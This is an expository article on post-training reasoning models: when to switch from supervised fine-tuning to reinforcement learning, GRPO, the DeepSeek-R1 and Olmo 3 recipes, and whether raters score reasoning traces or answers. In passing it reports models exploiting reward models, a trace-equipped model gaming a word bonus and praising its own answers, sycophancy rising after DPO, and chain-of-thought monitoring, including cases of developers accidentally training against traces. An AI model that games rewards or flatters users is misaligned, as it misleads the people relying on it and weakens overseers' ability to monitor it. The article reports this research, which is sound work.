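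The experiments on combining skills seem to conflict. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave their model chains of three to five small problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if fine-tuning had included some chains of two problems, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the model could solve each problem separately. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

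Qu offers a plausible way to reconcile them. In tests on three small models, some could perform each operation reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete correct solution during training and so earned no reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the operations was enough to produce some successes, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. On this view, what a model can learn depends on whether it has the component skills and whether it ever combines them by chance. This fits how GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers.

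The controlled experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so they don't settle what much longer training does to a large model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues themselves cite work in which new abilities seem to appear after prolonged training on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which compares the rival explanations on hard competition problems, says the question is still debated. Its subtitle, *A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make*, suggests that reinforcement learning's contribution is small in extent but goes beyond copying the base model.

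Selection is enough to make showing steps a habit, though, because pretrained models can already write worked solutions, as Wang and Zhou showed. The dispute is over whether training adds anything new to what those solutions contain.

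## When to move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already sometimes writes, so its outcome depends on the model it starts from. If a developer does too little supervised fine-tuning first, the model may never solve the training problems, but after too much it may give nearly the same answer every time, leaving no meaningfully different answers to compare.

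### What the first stage has to supply

The reward program has to be able to find the answer. If it looks for a number in a box and the model writes "Joe throws 375 punches", the model gets no reward even if 375 is correct. A modest number of demonstrations with boxed answers, a clear prompt, or a format reward like R1-Zero's can fix this.

The model also needs some chance of success. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's mean, so it learns nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong (every reward and the mean are 0) or always gets right (all are 1). If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones is

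$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16, while several smaller studies used groups of 8:

| Chance that one answer is right | Mixed groups, $G = 8$ | Mixed groups, $G = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |

Fine-tuning that raises a model's chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1% to 10% makes a group of 16 attempts about 50 times as likely to include a success and so be useful for reinforcement learning.

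An average score may not show whether a model has this kind of variety. For example, two models could both get 50% on a test. If one has an even chance of solving each problem, nearly all its groups are mixed. If the other always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, none of its groups are mixed and it learns nothing.

Imitation doesn't need a lucky success, because the demonstration supplies the text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, explain the relation by writing fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning. For a demonstration $y_d$,

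$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_d \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y_d\}}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x)} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

The left side is the direction in which fine-tuning moves the parameters. The right side is the direction in which reinforcement learning moves them when the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. A demonstration with a probability of one in a thousand gets a reward of 1,000, which exactly offsets how rarely the model would write it.

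### The options

A developer can skip fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Others start with a few thousand worked solutions, or with hundreds of thousands. Mixed methods use demonstrations and rewards in the same stage, mostly to help with problems that the model can't yet solve:

- LUFFY adds an expert's solutions to the model's own when it trains on a problem.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it finish. For Joe's question, that might be "5 rounds of 3 minutes is 15 minutes."
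- ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training, and fine-tunes on problems that the model failed.
- HPT, also known as UPT, chooses between imitation and reinforcement learning for each problem, according to how often the model succeeds.
- SRFT adds the two losses together, with weights that change during training.

A model that skips supervised fine-tuning may still have seen demonstrations. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. But Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the later part of that base model's training.

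### DeepSeek-R1: fine-tuning twice

For the released DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues started again from the pretrained model and alternated between the two kinds of training:

1. **Short fine-tuning.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems. The researchers kept the right and readable ones, then used human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite them in a conversational style.
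2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** A program checked the results, and an extra reward encouraged the model to reason in one language.
3. **Long fine-tuning.** The model from the previous stage wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered for correctness. The researchers added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and translation.
4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** This took 1,700 steps. Reward models for general requests came in only for the last 400, because longer training against them seemed to let the policy exploit them.

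DeepSeek calls the first stage a cold start. Lambert puts it at over 100,000 examples, but *DeepSeek-R1* itself says thousands. These are the scores (%) after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
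| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The pretrained model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations raised the score by over 40 points, although part of that gain may come from a difference in prompts. The demonstrations also took more work to produce than one might expect for so few examples, because DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero to get them.

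The four training stages gained little over R1-Zero in competition mathematics. The final model scores 1.9 points higher on AIME and 9.3 points lower on CNMO, and Guo and colleagues mark the best score on each test as statistically significant. The final model is better at following instructions and answering general requests. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower mathematics scores after the first stage to the small number of demonstrations. Rewriting the solutions may also have removed something useful, and DeepSeek acknowledges that human preferences about style may limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw reasoning.

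### Olmo 3: preference tuning in between

Olmo 3 is fully open: the Allen Institute published its data, code and intermediate models. Its reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, then preference tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at every stage. They also say DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone could do, and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

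The comparisons for DPO need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. These labels show only which model wrote each answer, so the model being trained can pick up any habit that distinguishes the larger model, whether or not it makes answers better.

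After an extended run of reinforcement learning, the resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as the much larger R1. Post-training took about 9 of the project's first 56 days, which don't include the extended run.

The order of the training stages isn't settled. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published stages of several open models. Apertus 1.5 went from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, then to DPO, and then to a final alignment stage.

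### The case for long fine-tuning

The two recipes don't show what would have happened if the developers had switched earlier or later. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and started reinforcement learning from several points during that training.

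To decide when fine-tuning was complete, they measured the loss on 199 held-out solutions. They called the model stable while this loss was within 2% of its minimum, and severely overfitted once it rose at least 10% above it. For each starting point, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores during reinforcement learning and estimated the level the curve would eventually approach.

Ding and colleagues recommend fine-tuning until the held-out loss levels off, then switching to reinforcement learning. Switching early, after 69.8 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), gave an estimated ceiling of 80.7 points. Switching in the stable period, after ten times as much fine-tuning, gave an estimated 84.0. On a smaller and easier set of 102,000 solutions, the ceiling fell sharply when fine-tuning continued into severe overfitting.

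The ceilings are extrapolations, though. In the paper's comparison of methods, adding reinforcement learning after long fine-tuning raised the score from 76.9 to 78.1. The tests also lean towards easy problems, since 1,317 of the 2,157 questions come from GSM8K and only 50 from AIME.

Their check on a smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B, uses the best scores actually reached within 200 steps of reinforcement learning:

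| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easier ones | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 102,000 harder ones | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

Without demonstrations, this model was almost never right, and reinforcement learning improved it very little. With the largest dataset, switching before the loss had levelled off gave at most 65.5, compared with 70.4 for switching afterwards. But reinforcement learning added less than 3 points in every row, so the table mostly shows the value of more demonstrations. A longer run might have narrowed the gap between early and late switching.

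### When a high score after fine-tuning misleads

Developers often pick the fine-tuned model with the highest score and then train it with reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models to check whether this works. Among versions of Llama 3 8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

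Repeating the same examples during supervised fine-tuning can produce a misleading score. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model scored better after eight passes through the data than after two, but worse once reinforcement learning was done. Some repetition was useful, since two passes through half the examples usually beat one pass through all of them.

Choosing short solutions had a similar effect. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during fine-tuning but scored lower after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains little from them. A developer who chooses demonstrations by their immediate effect on the score may therefore pick ones that show too little of the reasoning.

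Held-out loss and pass@64 predicted the final result much better than the ordinary score. In one test, where half of the Llama models were used to predict the results of the other half, the ordinary score explained 57% of the variation, held-out loss 88%, and pass@64 87%. Pass@64 makes sense as a predictor because it counts problems that the model solves only occasionally, which produce mixed groups. It also works for comparing different sets of demonstrations, unlike loss, which isn't comparable across datasets.

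### Models that become hard to train

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, looked at what goes wrong inside an overtrained model. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for either 2 or 32 passes through a set of mathematics solutions, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. These are average scores over five mathematics tests and three other tests, with each group counting for half:

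| Fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly undone | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model with 32 passes started slightly ahead but finished behind. It was far more certain of each next token, with an entropy (a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread) of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. During reinforcement learning, its gradients were larger, but its parameters moved less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity.

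They partly undid the fine-tuning by averaging the model's parameters equally with the base model's, then restoring the base model's values in the small share of neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions. Together, these steps almost halved the score before reinforcement learning but gave the highest score after it. Averaging alone reached 17.0, so most of the recovery came from that simpler step. They also tried DFT, a loss that weights each token by its predicted probability to weaken the push on unlikely tokens, but it reached only 15.2.

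Thirty-two passes over the data is an extreme case, although InstructGPT used 16. The results on other tasks are also less clear. With Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent, longer fine-tuning lowered the final score on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but raised it on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1).

### Fine-tuning first against mixing the two

Mixed methods avoid the timing problem by combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead of switching from one to the other. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the published comparisons that seemed to favor these methods used a faulty baseline. The training program DeepSpeed processed each batch in several pieces, but in one common configuration it updated the model using only the first piece. A second error gave the wrong weight to answers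 of different lengths. Correcting both errors raised the score after fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0 on a selection of tests.

They then trained on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, using the same problems for fine-tuning and for 500 steps of GRPO. The mixed methods' results in this table are the ones that their developers published:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five mathematics tests |
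|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |

The difference is much larger for Llama, which Limozin and colleagues attribute to there being less mathematics in its pretraining data. After fine-tuning, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60% of its answers correct. In their own runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT, Llama started near zero and never passed 30%. The published Llama results used a simpler prompt, which may explain part of the gap in the table.

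Qwen still scored 55.6 with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate, using about half as much computation as LUFFY. Mixed training did better in one comparison, on science and general-knowledge tests, with SRFT scoring 62.5 and the two-stage method 59.9.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked better than mixed methods when Ding and colleagues started from a properly fine-tuned model, a case Limozin and colleagues didn't test. For mathematics, the evidence therefore favours running supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as two separate stages.

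### Why the advice on timing differs

Much of the apparent conflict over long fine-tuning arises because studies use "long" differently. Ding and colleagues had 889,000 solutions, enough to train a model for a long time before it overfits, while Liu and colleagues repeated a fixed set 32 times. Both found that severe overfitting hurts, so the number of steps matters less than whether the held-out loss has started to rise. A developer could fine-tune until that loss levels off, then compare the candidate models by pass@64 before starting reinforcement learning.

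The studies disagree about how much fine-tuning helps. Kang and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-4B's score substantially but left the result after reinforcement learning unchanged or worse. Ding and colleagues found large benefits for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than one of those models and smaller than the other.

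Pretraining data is a more plausible explanation. A model that has already read many worked solutions has less to gain from demonstrations, and the Llama model, which started at 2.1, had the most to gain. This explanation is hard to check because, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, most such research uses models whose developers haven't published the pretraining data.

The studies also use different measures. Liu and colleagues emphasise the improvement during reinforcement learning, which tends to be smaller for a model that starts with a higher score. The final score is a fairer basis for choosing when to switch, though both measures support the same conclusion in their mathematics experiment. Ding and colleagues' ceilings assume unlimited reinforcement learning, while the other studies report results from limited runs.

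All these timing experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. R1-Zero shows that a much larger model can do very well without a supervised fine-tuning stage, but it doesn't show how the best time to switch changes with model size.

### Which habits survive the switch

When the reward depends only on the result, a habit that doesn't affect accuracy should stay about as common as it was after fine-tuning.

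Habits from supervised fine-tuning can last through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's rewritten demonstrations were in the first person, and R1 still tends to write "I" while solving a problem, whereas R1-Zero preferred "we" or no pronoun. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how Olmo 3's reasoning and conversational versions choose between gambles. The differences seem to date from supervised fine-tuning, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning changed the choices systematically. Habits from preference tuning can last as well. In the sycophancy study, Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. During DPO, Ettinger and colleagues also trained the conversational version to be brief, and it remained brief afterwards.

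Reinforcement learning can shorten answers when the demonstrations are longer than they need to be. After fine-tuning on R1's solutions, Limozin and colleagues' Qwen model wrote about 5,000 tokens per answer. Reinforcement learning cut this to about 3,700 while accuracy rose. R1-Zero's answers had grown from hundreds of tokens to thousands under a similar reward, so whether answers get longer or shorter depends partly on how long they were before reinforcement learning.

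R1's training needed a separate reward to keep the model to one language, and that reward slightly lowered performance. This suggests that mixing languages helped a little. If so, rewarding only correct results would tend to bring the mixing back.

R1 also first learned from demonstrations to show users the steps of a solution. R1-Zero gave only the final result after its reasoning, so it would have ended its response to Joe's question with "375". For R1, DeepSeek had a model add a short written solution to each cold-start example. Even the sample answer for 5 + 4 has two numbered steps before the boxed 9. A program that checks only the boxed answer gives the same reward with or without those steps, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for adding or dropping them.

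## Models that reason before answering: which part of the output is rated

For each request, a reasoning model works on the problem in a reasoning trace and then writes an answer for the user. OpenAI's o1 made this format widely known in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later. Some models let the user turn the trace on or off. Lambert gives Qwen3 as an example in *Lecture 5* of a course based on his book.

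InstructGPT's labellers had only one text to judge. With a reasoning model, a developer must decide whether the rating covers the trace, the answer or both. Suppose the working in the four answers about Joe's punches moves into the trace, and the user sees only a number:

| Output | Trace | Answer | Rank, answer only | Rank, careful reader of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty | 375 | 1st, tied | 2nd |
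| B | Two right steps | 375 | 1st, tied | 1st |
| C | A false step, then a right one | 375 | 1st, tied | 3rd |
| D | A right step, then a slip | 365 | 4th | 4th |

A labeller who gets only the answers can't tell A, B and C apart. Three of the six comparisons are between identical texts, and the other three depend entirely on the number. The labeller can no longer prefer D to A for its thorough-looking working, but also loses an easy way to catch the mistake, because "15 times 25 is 365" is quicker to check than a bare "365".

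### What developers say they rate

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, ruled out training user preferences into the trace. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. It argued that this requires the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". OpenAI hid the raw trace and showed users a summary written by a model, because it didn't want them to see an unaligned trace and because of user experience and competitive advantage.

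In the same announcement, OpenAI says it built its rules for model behaviour into o1's chain of thought, which seems to contradict the ban. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes how the developers made demonstrations whose traces refer to the safety rules, then used supervised fine-tuning on both the traces and the answers. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if the ban applies to rewards during reinforcement learning and not to supervised fine-tuning.

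According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its reward model for harmlessness scored the whole output, because harmful content could appear in the reasoning or the summary. DeepSeek also rewarded the reasoning directly for keeping to one language.

DeepSeek used its DeepSeek-V3 model instead of people to make the helpfulness comparisons. The model judged each pair of answers four times, with their order randomised, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs whose scores differed clearly enough. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. None of the prompts were reasoning questions, so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether an arithmetic answer should show its steps.

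*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, suggested that developers may have to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the trace, even if this reduces performance. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, writing as individuals, published a joint position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor traces and take this into account when they train and release models. They think a developer might reasonably rate the reasoning process if doing so greatly improved a model's alignment and made monitoring only slightly harder.

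They make no recommendation on whether users should see the trace. Users could report problems in it, but a public trace would pressure developers to make it look safe.

By 2026, developers were reporting that they had rated traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several cases. In the largest, Anthropic exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reward could have depended on the exposed traces, though it may not always have done so. OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces in runs for models including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It said that it still aimed to avoid this, an aim that had changed little since 2024.

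### How a rating of the answer trains the trace

Leaving the trace out of the rating doesn't leave it out of training. Write $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer. The model samples both, and the reward $r(x, y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) \big) \Big].$$

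The first term in the inner brackets makes the trace more likely, and the second makes the answer more likely. The same reward multiplies both, so over many samples training favours traces that tend to lead to high-scoring answers.

For example, someone asks for a dinner menu for a guest who is allergic to nuts. One trace mentions the allergy and leads to a safe menu, while another omits it and leads to a menu with satay. A labeller who prefers the first menu also strengthens the habit of listing the guest's requirements, without reading either trace. But a false remark in the first trace would also be strengthened if the menu was right, like the false line in C.

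This kind of training can also change how much a model reasons. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that a reward for correct final answers moved a model towards its thinking mode. It suggests that GRPO's advantages may favour responses that resemble thinking. To test this, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 256 questions, took one training step with the resulting advantages, and measured how far the model's internal activity shifted.

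*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) is a theoretical paper that treats thinking as extra text outside the final answer that somehow improves the answer. Under that assumption, one of its theorems predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will lead a language model to think. The assumption has to be tested, and for general requests, thinking didn't improve the answers at first.

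### Two experiments with preferences for answers

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, applied the method to general requests, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

1. The model wrote its thoughts and then a response, eight times for each instruction.
2. A judge model scored the responses without receiving the thoughts.
3. The researchers paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one, thoughts included, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.
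4. They repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions in each.

For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way to respond directly. These are win rates (%) on two tests of general requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, responding directly | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| Before training, told to think first | 17.3 | 14.1 |
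| Trained to respond directly | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Trained to think first | 52.5 | 37.3 |

Preference training produced most of the improvement, whether or not the model generated thoughts. On AlpacaEval, the thinking model still trailed the direct model after one round. It scored 52.5 after three rounds and 50.8 after four, when the direct model scored 48.4, so its lead depends somewhat on the round compared.

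Thinking lowered scores at the start, so a model allowed to skip thinking would probably have learned to do so. Wu and colleagues prevented this by asking for thoughts in every prompt and treating outputs in the wrong format as rejected examples. Over four rounds, the thoughts became 30% to 61% shorter, depending on the prompt, whereas R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens.

The thinking model did better than the direct one on subjects including marketing, health and translation, but training made it worse at arithmetic. When told to output only the number, the original model solved 69.7% of GSM8K problems. After training, a direct model solved 51.3%, and the thinking models solved even fewer. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were mathematical, and the judge couldn't reliably check results.

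One of their examples shows what a model can learn from preferences between answers. Asked for the smallest breed of dog, the model drafted "Chihuahua" and then wrote that it would add interesting facts to make the response more engaging. The final version gives the breed and says that exceptional specimens reach "a mere" 25 cm, which is taller than the normal range of 15 to 23 cm given in the draft.

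Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained each model with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, both with and without a reasoning trace. A reward model trained on preference data scored only the answer. In most runs, they first fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the traces for models that would answer directly. The table gives the average score on three chat tests, which can be negative because one of them, WildBench, is scored from −100 to 100.

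| Starting model | Before RL, no trace | Before RL, trace | After RL, no trace | After RL, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not fine-tuned | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
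| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

The models with a trace finished ahead in all six cases. In the first two, their lead was larger before reinforcement learning than after, so it must have come from the demonstrations. In the other four, the lead grew during reinforcement learning. It rose from 4.0 points to 7.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for the other three models, most or all of the lead appeared at this stage. The last two cases are the most striking because no demonstrations had taught those models to use a trace.

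AI models graded these tests. In a small blind check by people, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a trace beat its counterpart on 31 of 50 prompts (62%) and lost on the other 19. This agrees with the AI grades, but a lead this size could easily be due to chance.

A trace can also help a model exploit its reward. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for responses containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of outputs from the model with a trace and 19% from the model without one. By step 100, both were at about 95%. Under the normal reward, the model with a trace used fewer bullet points than the model without one, but it praised its own answers more and offered further help at the end more often.

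### Rubric rewards

A developer can also replace the overall preference with a list of written criteria, called a rubric. A model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is typically the weighted share:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Lambert says that training now commonly combines rubrics with other rewards, and that the clean distinction between subjective and verifiable scoring is mainly useful for teaching.

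A rubric for Joe's question might give two points for the right total and one for containing no false statement. The developer could add one more point for showing how the total was reached. With the steps back in the visible answer, the scores would be:

| Answer | Without the criterion for working | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.25 |

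The extra criterion breaks the tie between A and B and gives C the same score as A. If the working stayed in a trace that the grader didn't receive, A, B and C would all score 0.75. The model could then earn the last point only by repeating its steps in the answer.

Whether a rubric should ask for visible working depends on the task. A proof needs it because the user is asking for the reasoning itself, so DeepSeekMath-V2's grading rules gave no credit to proofs with severe omissions. A mathematics tutor's answers need it too. A rubric for currency conversion probably shouldn't ask for it, because that would reward text few users want.

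There is little evidence here on how well rubrics train a model. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that other researchers had trained with checklists written by a language model. It averaged 32.1 on four chat and writing tests, compared with 48.3 for their own model with a reasoning trace. Their version without a trace averaged 42.0, so the trace explains less than half of the gap. The models also had different training data, so this is a weak test of rubrics themselves.

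### Reasoning on tasks without a checkable result

Some evidence supports the common assumption that training a model to reason helps only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A review by Sprague and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that chain-of-thought prompting brought little benefit outside mathematics and logic. In OpenAI's comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o on open-ended requests, human raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

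Models trained to reason about mathematics tend to be poor at conversation. On the four chat and writing tests, Bhaskar and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.8, while a Llama model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 19.9. Telling a model to think does not replace training it to think. When they told the 70-billion-parameter Llama to plan before responding, its average on three tests fell from 39.2 to 20.7.

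These results show that reasoning learned on checkable problems often fails to carry over to other requests. But models did learn to reason usefully about those requests in both experiments with preferences for answers, at least according to the judges. Bhaskar and colleagues found that a trace helped in chat but made little consistent difference on a set of competition mathematics problems, which is the opposite of the usual assumption.

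Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2 during the reasoning stage of reinforcement learning, then rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage, which added rewards for general requests. This suggests that the kind of reward matters, but the final stage mixed several rewards, so their separate effects are unclear. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the training comparisons using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so some of the rise may reflect training to score well with this kind of judge.

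How far to trust AI judges became a more serious question in November 2026. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written them. An AI judge, built from several models and tuned to match people's ratings of older stories, scored the same pairs. These are the shares of preferences (%) that went to the reasoning model:

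| Comparison | Human readers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, automatic reasoning effort | 60.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, high reasoning effort | 62.9 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 95.0 |
| All pairs | 55.2 | 98.3 |

None of the three human results differs reliably from 50%. The readers agreed with each other on overall preference only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in taste, because the readers were unanimous on a few pairs and most judged consistently by their own standards.

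The AI judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5 writes shorter sentences than GPT-4o. Sentence length can't fully explain the judge's choices, because R1 and V3 barely differ in sentence length and the judge still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because R1 and V3 share a pretrained model but differ in much of their later training, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in even more ways. With so few pairs, the researchers could also have missed a real preference of up to about 13 points. But the gap between people and the judge is far too large to dismiss.

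It weakens the case for reasoning on open-ended tasks but doesn't overturn it. Wu, Bhaskar and their colleagues compared models with the same starting point and similar training, and they used different judges. WildBench also checks responses against criteria written for each request. But almost all their evidence comes from AI judges, and if those judges favour the style of reasoning models, the benefit would look larger than it would to people. A larger study in which people compare matched models would settle much of this.

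### What labellers still decide about steps

When a model does its working in a trace, the choice between a direct and a step-by-step answer becomes a choice about how much of that working to repeat in the visible answer. For Joe's question, the answer could be "375", "375 (15 minutes at 25 a minute)" or all of B.

Labellers used to prefer answers with steps partly because writing out the steps made the result more accurate. When the model reasons in a separate trace before giving either answer, accuracy should be about the same with or without steps in the answer, so labellers who care only about the result would choose the version with steps only half the time. Any preference for steps beyond that is about presentation, including how easily the reader can check the answer.

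Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that 55% of the time labellers choose the version that repeats the working, and that the model starts by repeating it in half its answers. Under the formula for the best policy, with $\beta = 0.1$, the model would end up repeating it in 88% of its answers.

Developers already differ in how they include reasoning in the answer. OpenAI said it was teaching o1 to repeat in its answer useful ideas from its hidden trace, partly to make up for hiding the trace. DeepSeek added short written solutions to R1's first demonstrations. Wu and colleagues argue that most users don't want many intermediate steps, though such steps may help in mathematics.

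Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning trace may influence labellers' preferences if they can read it, even when the reward model later scores only the answer. A developer who wants to know how much step-by-step explanation users would like should therefore show labellers only what users will see.

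## Readable, correct and faithful steps: what happens when the reasoning itself is rewarded

If labellers do read the reasoning trace, they can reward it for more than one quality. A trace is legible if a person can easily follow and check it. It is correct if every step is right and leads to the right result. It is faithful if it is true to the process that in fact produced the result. A trace can have any of these properties without the others, as three traces for Joe's question show (the second uses the Chinese words for "rounds" and "minutes"):

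| Trace | How the model got 375 | Legible | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 plus 3 is 15 minutes. 15 times 25 is 375." | By these steps | Yes | No | Yes |
| "5 回合, each 3 分钟, is 15 分钟. 15 times 25 is 375." | By these steps | Not to someone who reads only English | Yes | Yes |
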